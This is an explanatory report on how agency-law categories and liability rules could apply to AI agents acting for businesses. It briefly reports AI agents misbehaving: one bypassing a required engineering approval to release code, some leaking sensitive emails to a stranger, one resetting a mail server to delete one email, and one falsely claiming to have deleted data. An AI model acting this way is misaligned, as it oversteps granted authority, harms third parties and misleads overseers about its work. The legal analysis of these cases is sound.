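# Which category of agency law fits AI agents that act for businesses

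## What does agency law decide, and why does the category matter?

Agency law is the branch of private law that governs what happens when one person acts for another. Companies depend on it because they can sign a lease or serve a customer only through someone else. Businesses now give some of that work to AI agents. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and acts over several steps towards a goal, using tools such as email, databases or payment systems. It may answer a complaint, order stock or change a customer's record, often before any employee has looked at the matter.

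When an AI agent's action goes wrong, somebody has to bear the loss. Courts already have rules for work that one person does on another's behalf. They sort the cases into four categories, all of which lawyers devised for people: the employee, the independent contractor, the commercial agent, and the mandatary of civil law (the tradition of Germany, Switzerland and France, where private law rests on codes). The categories differ in how closely the person who hands over the work directs it, and in who pays if it goes wrong.

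### Three parties and three questions

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of US case law that American judges often follow, defines agency by mutual consent. One person, the principal, shows that they want another to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the other agrees. Lawyers call the one who agrees the agent, but this report uses "legal agent" to distinguish that person from the software. Either party may be a company. Kleinberger's *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs* (2011) gives the examples of an apartment manager who checks a rental application and accepts the tenant for the owner, and a teller who takes a deposit for the bank. The tenant and the bank's customer are third parties, and most of the difficulty in agency law involves third parties.

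Agency law decides what the principal and the legal agent owe each other, when a contract the legal agent makes binds the principal, and when the principal must pay for a wrong the legal agent commits. The law treats these as separate questions, and their answers can differ on the same facts.

A legal agent owes the principal loyalty and must stay within the authority the principal has given, follow lawful instructions and work with proper care. The principal must cover the costs the legal agent incurs within that authority. Instructions rarely settle everything, though. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine an assistant who hears at three in the afternoon that a document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a courier that charges $150, although others charge $100 and $75. The choice is probably within the assistant's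 actual authority, because the employer never mentioned price, the matter was urgent, and a reasonable assistant could have believed that the employer would approve. If so, the employer must reimburse the $150.

Actual authority is the power that the principal has given the legal agent, including whatever the legal agent can reasonably read into the instructions. It is enough to bind the principal to a contract. But a third party usually cannot see what the principal told the legal agent, so courts also recognise apparent authority, which exists when the principal has led the third party reasonably to believe that the legal agent has authority. *Agency and Employment Law* (Hosmanek, 2022) gives the example of Arthur, who has bought materials at a lumber yard on Paul's account since the spring. Arthur's job ends on October 31. On November 1 he buys another load and charges it to Paul. Arthur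 has breached his duty to Paul, but the sale is valid and Paul has to pay, because nobody told the lumber yard that Arthur's job had ended.

Desai and Riedl explain that third parties need this protection because principals could otherwise disown any contract that their legal agents had no permission to make. Principals would keep the profitable contracts and drop the rest, and sellers would stop dealing with legal agents. The protection applies only if the third party's belief in the agent's authority traces back to something the principal said or did. A stranger who walks into the lumber yard and claims to buy for a building firm does not bind the firm. The firm can still adopt the purchase afterwards, which is called ratification, and in some circumstances its silence counts as adoption.

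### Liability for fault, strict liability and vicarious liability

Separate rules govern torts against outsiders. A tort is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract, such as injuring someone through carelessness. Three grounds for making a person pay for a tort recur throughout the debate on AI agents.

Liability for fault means that a person pays for harm because they behaved badly, usually by taking too little care. A removal firm that hires a driver without checking for a licence is liable for its own carelessness when the driver hits a cyclist. The common form is negligence, which in English law requires a duty of care, a failure to meet the required standard, and foreseeable harm that results, according to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of a July 2026 statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce. The taskforce is a group of lawyers and judges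 that publishes views on how English law applies to new technology. A principal can be negligent in choosing, directing or supervising a legal agent. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) treats negligent hiring and supervision as the principal's primary liability because the fault is the principal's own.

Strict liability means that a person must pay for harm without proof of fault, because of what that person owns, makes or does. The classic English case is *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a reservoir burst into a neighbouring mine and the reservoir's owner had to pay, although he had not been careless himself. Makers of defective products face a similar rule in many countries.

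Vicarious liability means that one person pays for another's wrong because of the relationship between them. If a bakery's employed driver runs over a pedestrian while delivering bread, the bakery must compensate the pedestrian, however carefully it chose and trained the driver. This resembles strict liability for the bakery, but the pedestrian must still show that the driver committed a wrong. That requirement distinguishes vicarious liability from strict liability proper and makes it awkward to apply to software.

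In US law the rule covers wrongs that an employee commits within the scope of employment, which roughly means conduct that belongs to the job. It does not ordinarily cover wrongs committed by independent contractors. In Hosmanek's example, a plumber causes a traffic accident while rushing to repair a leak, and the homeowner owes nothing. However, some duties, which lawyers call non-delegable, stay with the person who holds them no matter who does the work. If the homeowner hires a firm to dig a sewer line and the firm leaves the trench unguarded, a passer-by who falls in can claim from the homeowner as well as the firm.

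The grounds overlap in practice. After a delivery accident, the injured person may argue both that the employer supervised the driver badly and that the employer must pay for the driver's carelessness regardless. The two arguments require different proof. To show bad supervision, the claimant needs evidence about what went on inside the employer's business, which an outsider seldom has.

### The four categories

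| Category | Who directs the work | Who answers for wrongs to outsiders | Who can bind whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | The employer, which has the right to control how the employee works | The employer, vicariously, for wrongs within the scope of employment; the employee too | The employee binds the employer, as far as actual or apparent authority goes |
| Independent contractor | The contractor; the client specifies the result | As a rule the contractor; the client for its own fault or a non-delegable duty | The contractor normally binds only itself, unless the client gives it authority |
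| Commercial agent | The commercial agent, within the principal's reasonable instructions | As a rule the commercial agent, with exceptions | The commercial agent negotiates for the principal, and binds it if it has authority to conclude contracts |
| Mandatary | The mandatary, following the mandator's instructions | As a rule the mandatary; the mandator in some cases of close control | The mandatary binds the mandator if it has power to represent the mandator |

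In EU law, a commercial agent is a self-employed intermediary with continuing authority to negotiate sales or purchases of goods for a principal, such as a representative who sells one manufacturer's shoes to shops across a region for commission. Mandate is the civil-law contract by which one person, the mandatary, undertakes to handle a matter for another, the mandator. A Swiss client who hires a lawyer or an asset manager normally does so under a mandate.

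The rows can overlap. A shop assistant is an employee and also has authority to sell the shop's goods. A commercial agent is usually self-employed, like an independent contractor, but acts for a principal. For the purpose of vicarious liability, the American Law Institute defines an employee as a legal agent whose principal has the right to control the "manner and means" of the work. Hosmanek accordingly treats employees as usually legal agents, and contractors as legal agents only in some circumstances.

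The relevant category of agency therefore depends on the legal consequence someone wants. Kleinberger would replace the question "is this person an agent?" with "For the purposes of [specified consequence], is X an agent of Y?" If a pedestrian wants compensation from a driver's firm, the issue is whether the driver is an employee. If a tenant has left a notice with the landlord's caretaker and the landlord denies having received it, employment hardly matters, and the court will look at the caretaker's authority.

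Agency law's categories also matter before anything has gone wrong. Kleinberger describes how a business lawyer works out which categories a client's plan would fall into, then changes the plan to avoid the expensive ones while keeping most of what the client wanted. Businesses that use AI agents are likely to do the same, and the categories would then affect how much control they choose to keep and document.

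This kind of planning has limits. Franchise agreements often declare that the franchisee is not the franchisor's agent, but courts treat the declaration only as evidence of the real relationship. Hosmanek quotes a North Dakota agency that told real estate brokers that the "independent contractor" forms they made their staff sign "are meaningless if the worker is in fact an employee."

### What AI agents do in a business, and who stands behind them

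In the spring of 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) convened more than twenty lawyers, academics and industry representatives to discuss who is responsible for what AI agents do. The resulting paper, *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (IMDA, 2026), lists coding assistants, customer service agents, personalised retail assistants and software that runs office workflows among the systems companies use today. Unlike earlier chatbots, these systems act. A chatbot might draft a reply about a refund for an employee, who then decides whether to pay, while an AI agent with the right permissions can look up the order, check it against the refund policy, send the money and amend the record.

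Desai and Riedl point to an online company that the *New York Times* reported on in April 2026. Its chief executive used AI tools to set up the shop, produce the advertisements and handle customer service. The software sometimes quoted wrong prices. He honoured them and kept testing the software to prevent more errors. If he had refused, a court would have faced the same contract question as with the lumber yard, whether the business had led its customers to believe that the quoted price was valid.

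AI agents do not always follow their instructions. A member of the Singapore group described one that had fixed a fault in a company's software and was supposed to get the head of engineering's approval before releasing the change. The head of engineering was off work in another time zone, and the AI agent found a way around the approval step and released the change. An employee who did this would have broken the duty to stay within actual authority, and the company could discipline or dismiss them. The company has no such remedy against the software, though it can remove the AI agent's permissions or seek redress from the system's supplier.

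An AI agent usually involves more than one company. The developer trains the AI model. The vendor uses that model to build the agent and supplies it to customers. The deployer, such as a shop, bank or airline, uses the agent for its own purposes. IMDA divides the chain more finely and lists the firms that provide tools and building platforms separately. One company may fill several of these roles. For example, a large deployer may build its own agent, and some developers sell finished ones.

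Developers choose the training data, test the model for safety and build in general safeguards, but they see little of how a particular customer uses it. Vendors select the tools, write standing instructions and decide whether the product has features for human approval. Deployers choose the task, decide which records the AI agent may read, change or delete, and set the procedures for staff to oversee it. IMDA's group observed that parties closer to the deployer's end of the chain tend to know more about the particular use but have less power to alter the model's basic behaviour. This matters for any rule about oversight because a deployer can withdraw a permission in minutes but may be unable to retrain the model.

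Contracts between these companies allocate much of the risk, and the stronger party can often shift it to the weaker one. These contracts do little for third parties, who have not signed them and generally cannot enforce them. An injured third party therefore usually needs a claim in tort, and the deployer is an obvious defendant. Burges Salmon reports the UK taskforce's view that a careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, while the developer of a general-purpose model will in most circumstances not be liable for uses it could not foresee.

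### Applying a category and borrowing one

A proposal to treat an AI agent "as an employee" can mean two things. It can mean that an AI agent already meets the legal definition of an employee, so the rules on employees govern it. It can also mean that the law should extend some of those rules to AI agents, even if they do not meet the definition. For example, a legislature could make deployers liable for the wrongs of their AI agents, as employers are for those of their staff, without classifying the software as an employee.

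Whether a category applies depends on statutes, cases and definitions, and the usual definitions require a legal agent to be a person, which is an obstacle for software. Whether a category is worth borrowing depends on the reasons behind its rules and on whether those reasons hold for software. Some rules work by threatening the legal agent with lost pay or a lawsuit, but Desai and Riedl note that a program is "not cognizant of penalties" in the way a human being is. The rule on apparent authority instead protects a third party who relied on appearances that the principal created, and a customer can rely on a price quoted by software as easily as on one quoted by a clerk.

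Scholars have taken both positions, and sometimes move between them. Desai and Riedl resist the law professor Jonathan Zittrain's call "to take seriously the word agent in its legal and social sense". They argue that agency law should guide the treatment of AI agents, "but only by analogy". They use it to list harms to avoid and goals to meet, and then look for technical ways to do both, such as limiting what an AI agent can do through another company's systems. They also want developers to train models with the duty of loyalty in mind. A legislature that borrows by analogy can choose which rules to copy. It might adopt the employer's liability to outsiders but not sick pay, or adopt only the mandatary's duty to report.

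## Can software be a legal agent at all?

Software cannot be a legal agent under US common law, because the American Law Institute's definition of agency, which requires consent and control, applies only between persons. Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, lists the four kinds of person that the Institute's Restatement recognises: individuals, governmental bodies, organisations with "legal capacity to possess rights and incur obligations", and any other entity with that capacity. A Delaware corporation qualifies because Delaware's corporation statute gives it that capacity, but no statute does this for software. In comment e to § 1.04, the section that defines a person, the Institute rules out computer programs as either principals or legal agents.

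A legal agent must be a person, so software cannot be one, however competent it is. By contrast, a child who is too young to make a binding contract alone can still make one for an adult principal, if the child understands enough to consent and to carry out the task. *Artificial Intelligence and Agents* (Seng and Tan, 2021) cites the Restatement's example of a parent who lets a child shop online. The child can bind the parent to a purchase, but the computer is not the parent's legal agent, "because it is not a person".

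Consent and control are separate requirements for agency. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* describes a US case in which a woman sued a website's operator and its commercial sponsor over a published email that accused her of possessing paintings looted in the Second World War. The sponsor had given the operator $8,000, but all the judges agreed that it was not vicariously liable, because the sponsorship agreement gave it no right to control what the operator published. A business that deploys an AI agent has more control than that sponsor, since it sets the agent's task and can switch it off. But Desai and Riedl point out that software cannot consent to anything, because people simply build and launch it.

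Powell notes, however, that the Institute classed programs as instrumentalities of their users only "at present", and argues that the drafters had simple automated programs in mind.

### Software as an instrument

Shortly before the Restatement appeared, Deborah DeMott, the Duke University law professor responsible for drafting it, compared an "electronic agent" to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. If the program malfunctions, even in a way that nobody anticipated, its user is in the same legal position as the user of any other faulty equipment.

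DeMott takes the same view of today's far more capable systems. Her 2026 article *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency*, which the contract scholar Eliza Mik discusses in *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026), calls agentic AI "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". It is the legal agent of neither, however independently it works. Mik explains that legal capacity comes from a decision of the legislature, not from computing power. There is also the practical reason that a legal agent needs assets of its own, because it is liable for losses it causes to its principal or to outsiders.

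Seng and Tan explain that an instrument can bind its user because the user acts through it, whereas a legal agent acts on the principal's behalf. In an example they take from the Restatement, an owner has trained a dog to fetch beer from the neighbourhood shop and pays the shop later. The owner has to pay even if the dog goes unprompted, and the dog's authority is irrelevant.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a model statute for the US states, follows the same reasoning. Its official commentary calls an electronic agent a tool and holds the user generally responsible for the results, because a tool has "no independent volition of its own". The commentary adds that courts might read the definition differently if software learned to act autonomously and not just automatically. Courts had already dealt with much simpler machines. In the English case *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking*,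 a garage owner made a contract with a driver when the machine at the entrance issued a ticket.

Part of the argument for the tool view is out of date. Seng and Tan relied on the limits of 2021 software, which could not solve an arbitrarily wide variety of tasks and, in their view, always stayed within parameters that people had set. They would reopen the question for a "Strong AI". Desai and Riedl describe AI agents built on language models as open-ended, with no discrete limit on the actions they can generate. DeMott's argument does not depend on such limits, because a more capable program is still not a person in law.

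*Acting with AI* (2026) applies the tool view only to "pure tool use", which it separates from collaborative planning and "autonomous drift". It makes this division because an AI agent may cause harm in a way that the user did not fully choose and the developer did not specifically foresee.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

A small-claims case from British Columbia illustrates the tool view, although the software was a chatbot that only answered questions. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page stating that the airline gave no bereavement discount after the trip. Moffatt bought tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back for C$1,630.36 and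 applied for the reduction on November 17. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not settle.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot", but did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for all the information there.

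Rivers held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. That tort requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance, and a resulting loss. He saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. Moffatt received C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and tribunal fees.

The airline's defence would probably have failed whether the chatbot was a tool or a legal agent, since a company is normally responsible for what its service staff tell customers about fares. The decision has little value as precedent. In an email to fellow private-law scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, sent five days after the decision, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level ruling with a rather superficial analysis.

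The Air Canada decision offers deployers little guidance on supervision. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, but he did not discuss how the airline had tested or monitored it, and the airline had not told him what kind of chatbot it was. Other deployers could learn from the case that a false answer may cost them money, but not which precautions would have been enough.

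### Agency law without legal status

In *Artificial Agents*, written well before today's AI agents existed, Samir Chopra and Laurence White propose applying agency law to software without making the software a legal person. This would be a form of "constructive" agency, the term lawyers use when the law assigns a status although some normal element is missing. Chopra and White point to Roman slaves, who were not legal persons but could make contracts for their masters. They also argue that Anglo-American law requires only a principal who is willing to be bound, not a contract between the principal and the legal agent. Legal systems that do require a contract would have to change their rules or consider personhood for software. All legal systems would need to adapt the rule that a legal agent must understand the act.

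The Roman example shows that a legal system can separate the power to bind someone from personhood, but not that US law has done so. The Restatement requires the legal agent's consent. A slave was also a human being who understood what a promise was, so the comparison helps little with the ways software differs from people.

Chopra and White care most about who bears the loss when software behaves erratically. Suppose a shop's AI agent sells a $900 printer for $9. If the AI agent is a mere tool, the shop is bound by the sale, though it may be able to recover its loss from the software's designer. If the AI agent is a legal agent without personhood, the shop can refuse the sale when it falls outside both actual and apparent authority. The buyer then has no claim against the software and may have to seek compensation from its designer. If the AI agent is a legal person, the shop can still refuse,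 but the buyer could sue the AI agent for exceeding its authority.

Deployers would thus sometimes fare better under agency law than under the tool view. Chopra and White thought the tool view would become unfair as software grew more autonomous, but expected it to last for some time. Contract law already gives deployers some relief. Seng and Tan cite a Singapore case in which a retailer's website automatically accepted orders for laser printers at very low prices. The court found that the orders had formed contracts but set the contracts aside because of the retailer's mistake.

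*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) distinguishes the legal status of an AI system from the attribution of its conduct and from its governance. If an AI agent deceives a customer, a court can ask whether the deception counts as the deployer's without deciding that the software is a legal person. The paper also proposes factors for deciding when a particular legal rule should treat AI-generated conduct as intentional. These could matter in a fraud claim where nobody at the deployer intended to deceive. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) likewise uses agency law as a framework for analysis, together with the economic theory of principal-agent problems, which studies what goes wrong when one party relies on another to act for it.

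### Legal personhood

Some lawyers think that agency law cannot apply to software without legal personhood. *AI as Agents* (2022), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, argues that agency law requires a declaration of intention, which software without legal personality cannot make. A legislature could meet this objection by making AI agents legal persons, but most of the scholars discussed here do not want it to.

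Shruti Rajagopalan considers personhood neither necessary nor sufficient (abstract in Marginal Revolution, *Governing agentic AI*, 2026). The law has long recognised nonhuman persons, among them corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but all of them have acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents act through software, and sometimes no identifiable human holds the responsible position. Chopra and White add that identity is a problem, because several communicating copies of one program could count as one entity or as a group. According to the law firm Jones Walker's summary of their paper, Gervais and Nay call personhood "a blunt instrument" and maintain that existing rules on agency and attribution achieve the same practical results.

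Some writers support legal personhood for software. Powell would recognise autonomous systems as persons because of their autonomy. He also describes a workaround from the law professor Shawn Bayern, who would put software in control of a limited liability company that has no individual members. The company is already a legal person and could serve as a legal agent. Bayern's scheme depends on the wording of each state's company statute, and a legislature could amend its statute to prevent this. The German scholar Gunther Teubner has proposed a narrower status, partial legal capacity. Chopra and White thought personhood unnecessary for explaining contracts, yet the publisher of their later book, *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, describes it as an argument for the legal personhood of such software.

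### Objections based on how AI agents work

In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues look beyond software's lack of legal status and ask whether AI agents could do what US agency law expects of a legal agent. They find problems with control, duties and deterrence.

Agency law assumes one principal who directs one legal agent, but an AI agent's developer, vendor and deployer all shape its behaviour. Outsiders can also interfere by hiding instructions in a document the AI agent will read, a technique called prompt injection. An earlier version of the paper, *Agents Aren't Agents* (2026), gives the example of a literary agency that uses AI agents to pitch novels to publishers. In that case, the agency is the novelist's legal agent, not its software.

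Agency law is very hard to apply literally when control of an AI agent is divided, because it is unclear who the principal is. Divided control is less of a problem when agency law is used as a template. A customer misled by a shop's AI agent doesn't need to know who trained the model to hold the shop responsible, because the shop chose to put the software in front of customers. But a rule that holds the shop responsible because it could have given better instructions assumes that those instructions would work, and the agent may also have instructions from its vendor that the shop can't see or change. Lee (2025) also argues, in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, that hidden controllers undermine the goals of agency law, but would redesign its tools instead of abandoning them.

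The second problem is that AI agents cannot fulfil a legal agent's duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. Cheong and colleagues cite several examples from Shapira and colleagues (2026). AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing bank details, medical records and other sensitive data after a stranger described the request as urgent. Another AI agent reset an entire mail server to delete one email. Another told a researcher that it had deleted certain names from its memory, although they remained in the text of the current session.

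These failures are good reasons not to trust an AI agent with duties of its own, but a deployer can still use those duties as a checklist. Cheong and colleagues write that a standard for judging a legal agent's conduct becomes "a design specification", which the principal or provider must build into the system beforehand.

The duty to keep the principal informed is harder to copy. Desai and Riedl believe that developers can require software to report to its user "with little room to disobey". That may be true of an automatic log of each action, but not of the AI agent's own account of its work, as the supposedly deleted names show. A deployer that wants to monitor an AI agent therefore needs records that the AI agent does not write itself.

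The third problem is that penalties do not deter software, so rules that discipline the legal agent, such as loss of pay for disloyalty, cannot usefully be applied to it, either literally or as models. Rules that make the principal pay can still work, because the principal is the business that deploys the software and can respond to costs. Cheong and colleagues doubt that the details of an employer's liability for its staff fit AI agents, but they accept the underlying idea that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk.

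They are less confident that a claimant could identify that party. Without logs and records of the instructions, a claimant may be unable to tell whether a harmful output resulted from insufficient testing, a risk that a company knowingly took, or a compromise to prevent some greater harm. They suggest two possible remedies, strict liability for certain kinds of harm and rules that shift the burden of proof to a defendant who controls the evidence.

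### Does the tool view make agency law unnecessary?

DeMott objects to using agency law as a template, warning that selective borrowing risks "unmooring legal terminology from the doctrinal specifics that anchor its meaning and significance." For instance, a company that calls its software a "digital employee" may lead customers to expect loyalty and judgement that the software lacks. DeMott still sees a use for some agency doctrines, including apparent authority. Mik suspects that even this is redundant, because if an AI agent is a tool, agency law isn't needed to hold its user liable.

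Mik's point is strong for contracts and for statements to customers, as the parking machine and the airline chatbot show, but weaker for accidents. Suppose a property manager's AI agent turns off a building's heating during a frost, a pipe bursts, and water ruins the stock of the shop next door. Where no strict liability applies, the shopkeeper must prove that the manager was careless. If the manager chose, tested and monitored the software with reasonable care, the shopkeeper may get nothing. Under a rule modelled on an employer's liability for its staff, the manager could have to pay anyway.

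The comparison with older tools also does little to show a deployer how closely to supervise an AI agent. Typewriters and fax machines do not plan their own next steps, so nobody had to work out how to supervise them.

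## What if the AI agent were treated as an employee?

Employers have always had to supervise workers who plan their own next steps. The law holds employers vicariously liable for those workers' mistakes under *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"). It also holds them liable for their own carelessness in hiring, training, supervising or keeping staff. Both rules could apply to AI agents only by analogy.

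### When an employer pays for an employee's wrong

Whether a worker is an employee depends mainly on the employer's right to control how the worker does the job. The right is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it. A firm that leaves an experienced bookkeeper alone all year is still the employer if it could change how the bookkeeper works. *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (Huberman, 2021) explains that Canadian courts also ask whether the worker is in business on their own account. The courts look at who supplies the equipment, whether the worker hires helpers, and who stands to make or lose money.

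An AI agent would meet most of this test. It has no business of its own, and the deployer chooses its tasks and can switch it off. Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, applies a similar list of factors from the American Law Institute's 1958 Restatement and finds that AI systems satisfy the vast majority. One factor, whether both sides believe they are creating an employment relationship, fits poorly because software has no beliefs about the relationship.

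The employee must also have committed a wrong. If a child runs in front of a bakery's van and no careful driver could have stopped in time, the driver was not negligent and the bakery owes nothing under this rule. If the driver was negligent, the injured person can sue the driver, the bakery or both, and the bakery can in principle recover its payment from the driver. Few drivers could afford a large judgment, though. Sykes (1988) points out in *The Boundaries of Vicarious Liability* that victims collect more under vicarious liability whenever the judgment exceeds the employee's assets.

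An employer is liable for an employee's wrong only if it falls within the scope of employment. If a bakery's driver has an accident while going two streets out of the way to buy lunch, which courts call a detour, the bakery is liable. It is not liable if the driver has taken the van to the coast for the weekend, which courts call a frolic. Forbidding the conduct does not by itself remove the employer's liability. If the bakery bans phones at the wheel and a driver crashes while reading a customer's text about a delivery, the bakery is still liable because reading the text was a careless way of doing the job.

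Courts differ on how to decide whether an act falls within the scope of employment. Under the current Restatement, an act falls outside the scope if it belongs to an "independent course of conduct" that the employee did not intend to serve the employer at all. Other courts consider the risks that the business creates. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunk Coast Guard seaman turned some wheels on the wall of a drydock for no apparent reason, and his ship fell against the dock and damaged it. He was not trying to serve the Coast Guard, but the court held the government liable because seamen regularly crossed the dock drunk, which made such damage a characteristic risk of running ships. The government would not have had to pay if he had broken something in the street on his way back.

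The Supreme Court of Canada took a similar approach in *Bazley v. Curry*, where an employee of a children's residential home had sexually assaulted children in its care. Although the assaults were the opposite of what the employer wanted, it was liable because the job had materially increased the risk of that kind of wrong. The difference between this risk test and one based on the worker's purpose matters for AI agents, because a purpose test is hard to apply when the worker is a program.

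### The employer's own duties

Each of the employer's own duties of care has a fairly natural counterpart for a deployer.

| Duty | How an employer might breach it | What a deployer would do |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Gives a new caretaker a master key without asking for references | Choose an AI agent suited to the task, and test it on realistic cases before giving it live access |
| Training | Puts a new employee on a forklift without showing them how to drive it | Write instructions that set limits and say when to hand a case to a person |
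| Supervision | Never checks the till or reads customers' complaints | Keep logs, review the work, and require approval for costly or irreversible steps |
| Retention | Keeps a carer on the same ward after reports of rough handling | Remove permissions or withdraw the AI agent after a known failure, and retest before restoring them |

Instructing an AI agent corresponds to training an employee, monitoring it corresponds to supervision, and correcting it corresponds mostly to retention. Testing comes before all three. A deployer can test an AI agent more thoroughly than an employer can test an applicant, for instance by running it through a thousand old complaints in an afternoon. But the deployer has to repeat the test when the vendor changes the underlying model, because the earlier result may be out of date.

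Training carries over less well to AI agents. A new employee can ask about an unclear instruction and will usually remember the answer. An AI agent may follow a written instruction in most cases but fail to follow it in an unusual one, so a sensible deployer would back up important instructions with technical limits. For example, a deployer that instructs an agent not to refund more than $200 would also use a payment system that blocks larger refunds.

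The employee analogy probably has its greatest effect on liability for retention. An employer that learns one driver is careless learns little about its other drivers, but if a deployer runs fifty copies of the same AI agent with the same instructions, a fault in one is likely to be present in all of them. A deployer that learned of one bad refund and left the other copies running would have trouble defending the next bad refund.

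*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) derives similar duties from general negligence law, without treating the software as an employee. Choosing an AI agent that is clearly unsuitable for its purpose is likely to be negligent. The deployer must also supervise the agent and keep reassessing whether to rely on it. Supervision may mean checking every output, checking only the notable ones, or reviewing overall performance. The level of supervision that is reasonable depends on how burdensome checking is, how much harm a mistake could cause, and whether the person checking could recognise one.

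These duties can also make an employer liable for conduct outside the scope of employment. Suppose the caretaker with the master key lets himself into a flat at night and attacks a tenant. A court applying the purpose test might well find that he was acting for himself, in which case the landlord would not be vicariously liable. The landlord could still be liable for giving him the key without checking his past. German law bases an employer's liability to outsiders on this kind of fault, but presumes the fault until the employer disproves it.

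### Who committed the wrong?

Respondeat superior makes an employer responsible for a wrong committed by another person. It is difficult to apply to an AI agent because, as Diamantis (2021) writes in *Algorithms Acting Badly*, "Only people act; and algorithms are not people." In the example of the burst pipe, a human caretaker who turned off the heating would have been careless, and the property manager would have to pay. If an AI agent turned it off, there would be no careless caretaker whose wrong the manager could be held responsible for.

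Lior would impose liability without requiring a wrongdoer. Lior finds the employment analogy useful mainly because it leads to strict liability for whoever controls the AI system, and less because software resembles servants. Lior accepts that the deployer's liability would technically be primary, because nobody else is liable in the first place. That could affect the deployer's insurance, since a policy may cover vicarious liability but not primary liability. The deployer also has no employee to recover the money from.

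Lior concedes that one could argue for strict liability directly, but defends the analogy because it gives judges who are not experts in technology a familiar way to reason. However, the analogy leaves out a limit that protects employers. The bakery is not liable if its driver could not have avoided the child, but a deployer under strict liability might have to pay for harm that the best human worker would also have caused.

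Huberman wants to keep that limit, because making deployers pay for all harm caused by autonomous machines would be a form of absolute liability "foreign to tort law". Huberman would instead compare the machine's outward behaviour with what a reasonable person would have done, so nobody would have to prove what went wrong inside the software. If a self-driving car misses a stop sign and hits a pedestrian, it has behaved negligently only if a reasonable driver would have seen the sign and avoided the collision.

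An example that Huberman takes from the law professor Ryan Abbott shows how this changes the inquiry. A crane operator misjudges where to put down a steel frame and drops it on a passer-by. In a second accident, the operator does everything right but the crane is defective and tips over. In a third, a computer operates the crane and makes the same mistake as the human operator. Abbott argues that courts now treat the computer's mistake as a product defect, like the fault in the second crane, but should treat it like the operator's mistake, because the computer has taken over the operator's job.

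Under this test, liability for the burst pipe would depend on whether a reasonable caretaker would have left the heating on. The manager would pay if the forecast clearly warned of frost, but probably not if every forecast predicted a mild night. The evidence would be the weather report and the heating record, which the shopkeeper can understand without hiring an expert in AI models.

In what Huberman calls a preliminary sketch, Huberman proposes that the law treat autonomous machines as "pure legal agents", which could create liability for their deployers but have no rights or liabilities themselves. Huberman argues that the usual requirements of consent and loyalty matter only when the agent is a person with their own interests, which a machine lacks. This is a reason to change the definition of agency, but it does not show that software already meets the current one.

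Huberman also had physical machines in mind, such as cars and surgical robots. In the article, "deployer" can mean the user or the distributor. The human standard is easy to apply to driving because most judges know how careful drivers behave. It is harder to apply to an AI agent that compares four thousand suppliers' offers in a minute, since no employee has done the job that way. The human standard could also be too lenient where software could easily have avoided a mistake that people often make.

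The law does not excuse a person's mistake because of a good overall record. Thirty years of safe driving, for example, do not excuse a driver who misses a stop sign today. Applying the human standard to software that makes fewer mistakes than people overall, but occasionally makes a very odd one, would therefore be no harsher than the way the law already treats people.

Some wrongs depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended, so comparing outward behaviour does not settle them. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin address this in an essay on "risky agents without intentions". Li reports in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that they assign legal responsibility to the people or companies in the position of principal, because AI agents have no intentions. They favour objective standards for conduct, which do not depend on what was in the actor's mind. Such standards work well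 for careless statements about a product, but they are a bigger change for fraud, where courts ordinarily look for someone who knew that the statement was false or did not care.

### Employed algorithms

The law already treats what employees do at work as the company's own conduct. Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, explains this by the company's control over employees, the benefit it gets from their work, and its ability to discipline and correct them. He argues that the same reasons justify treating what a company's algorithms do as the company's own conduct.

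In *Employed Algorithms*, Diamantis (2022) proposes that a company employs an algorithm if it exercises substantial control over it and derives substantial benefits from it. If an employed algorithm causes civil or criminal harm, he argues, the company should be liable just as it would be for a human employee. He has since become more demanding about such proposals. Most available models of vicarious liability fail his criteria in *Vicarious Liability for AI* (Diamantis, 2023), which include good outcomes for victims, realistic prospects of adoption and support for explainable software.

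A retailer that builds its own AI agent to set prices would clearly meet the 2022 test. A small shop that subscribes to a vendor's customer service agent benefits from it, but may control only a page of instructions and a few permissions. It is harder to say whether that control is substantial. If it isn't, the shop has a reason to keep its control small, which would be a poor result for a rule meant to encourage supervision.

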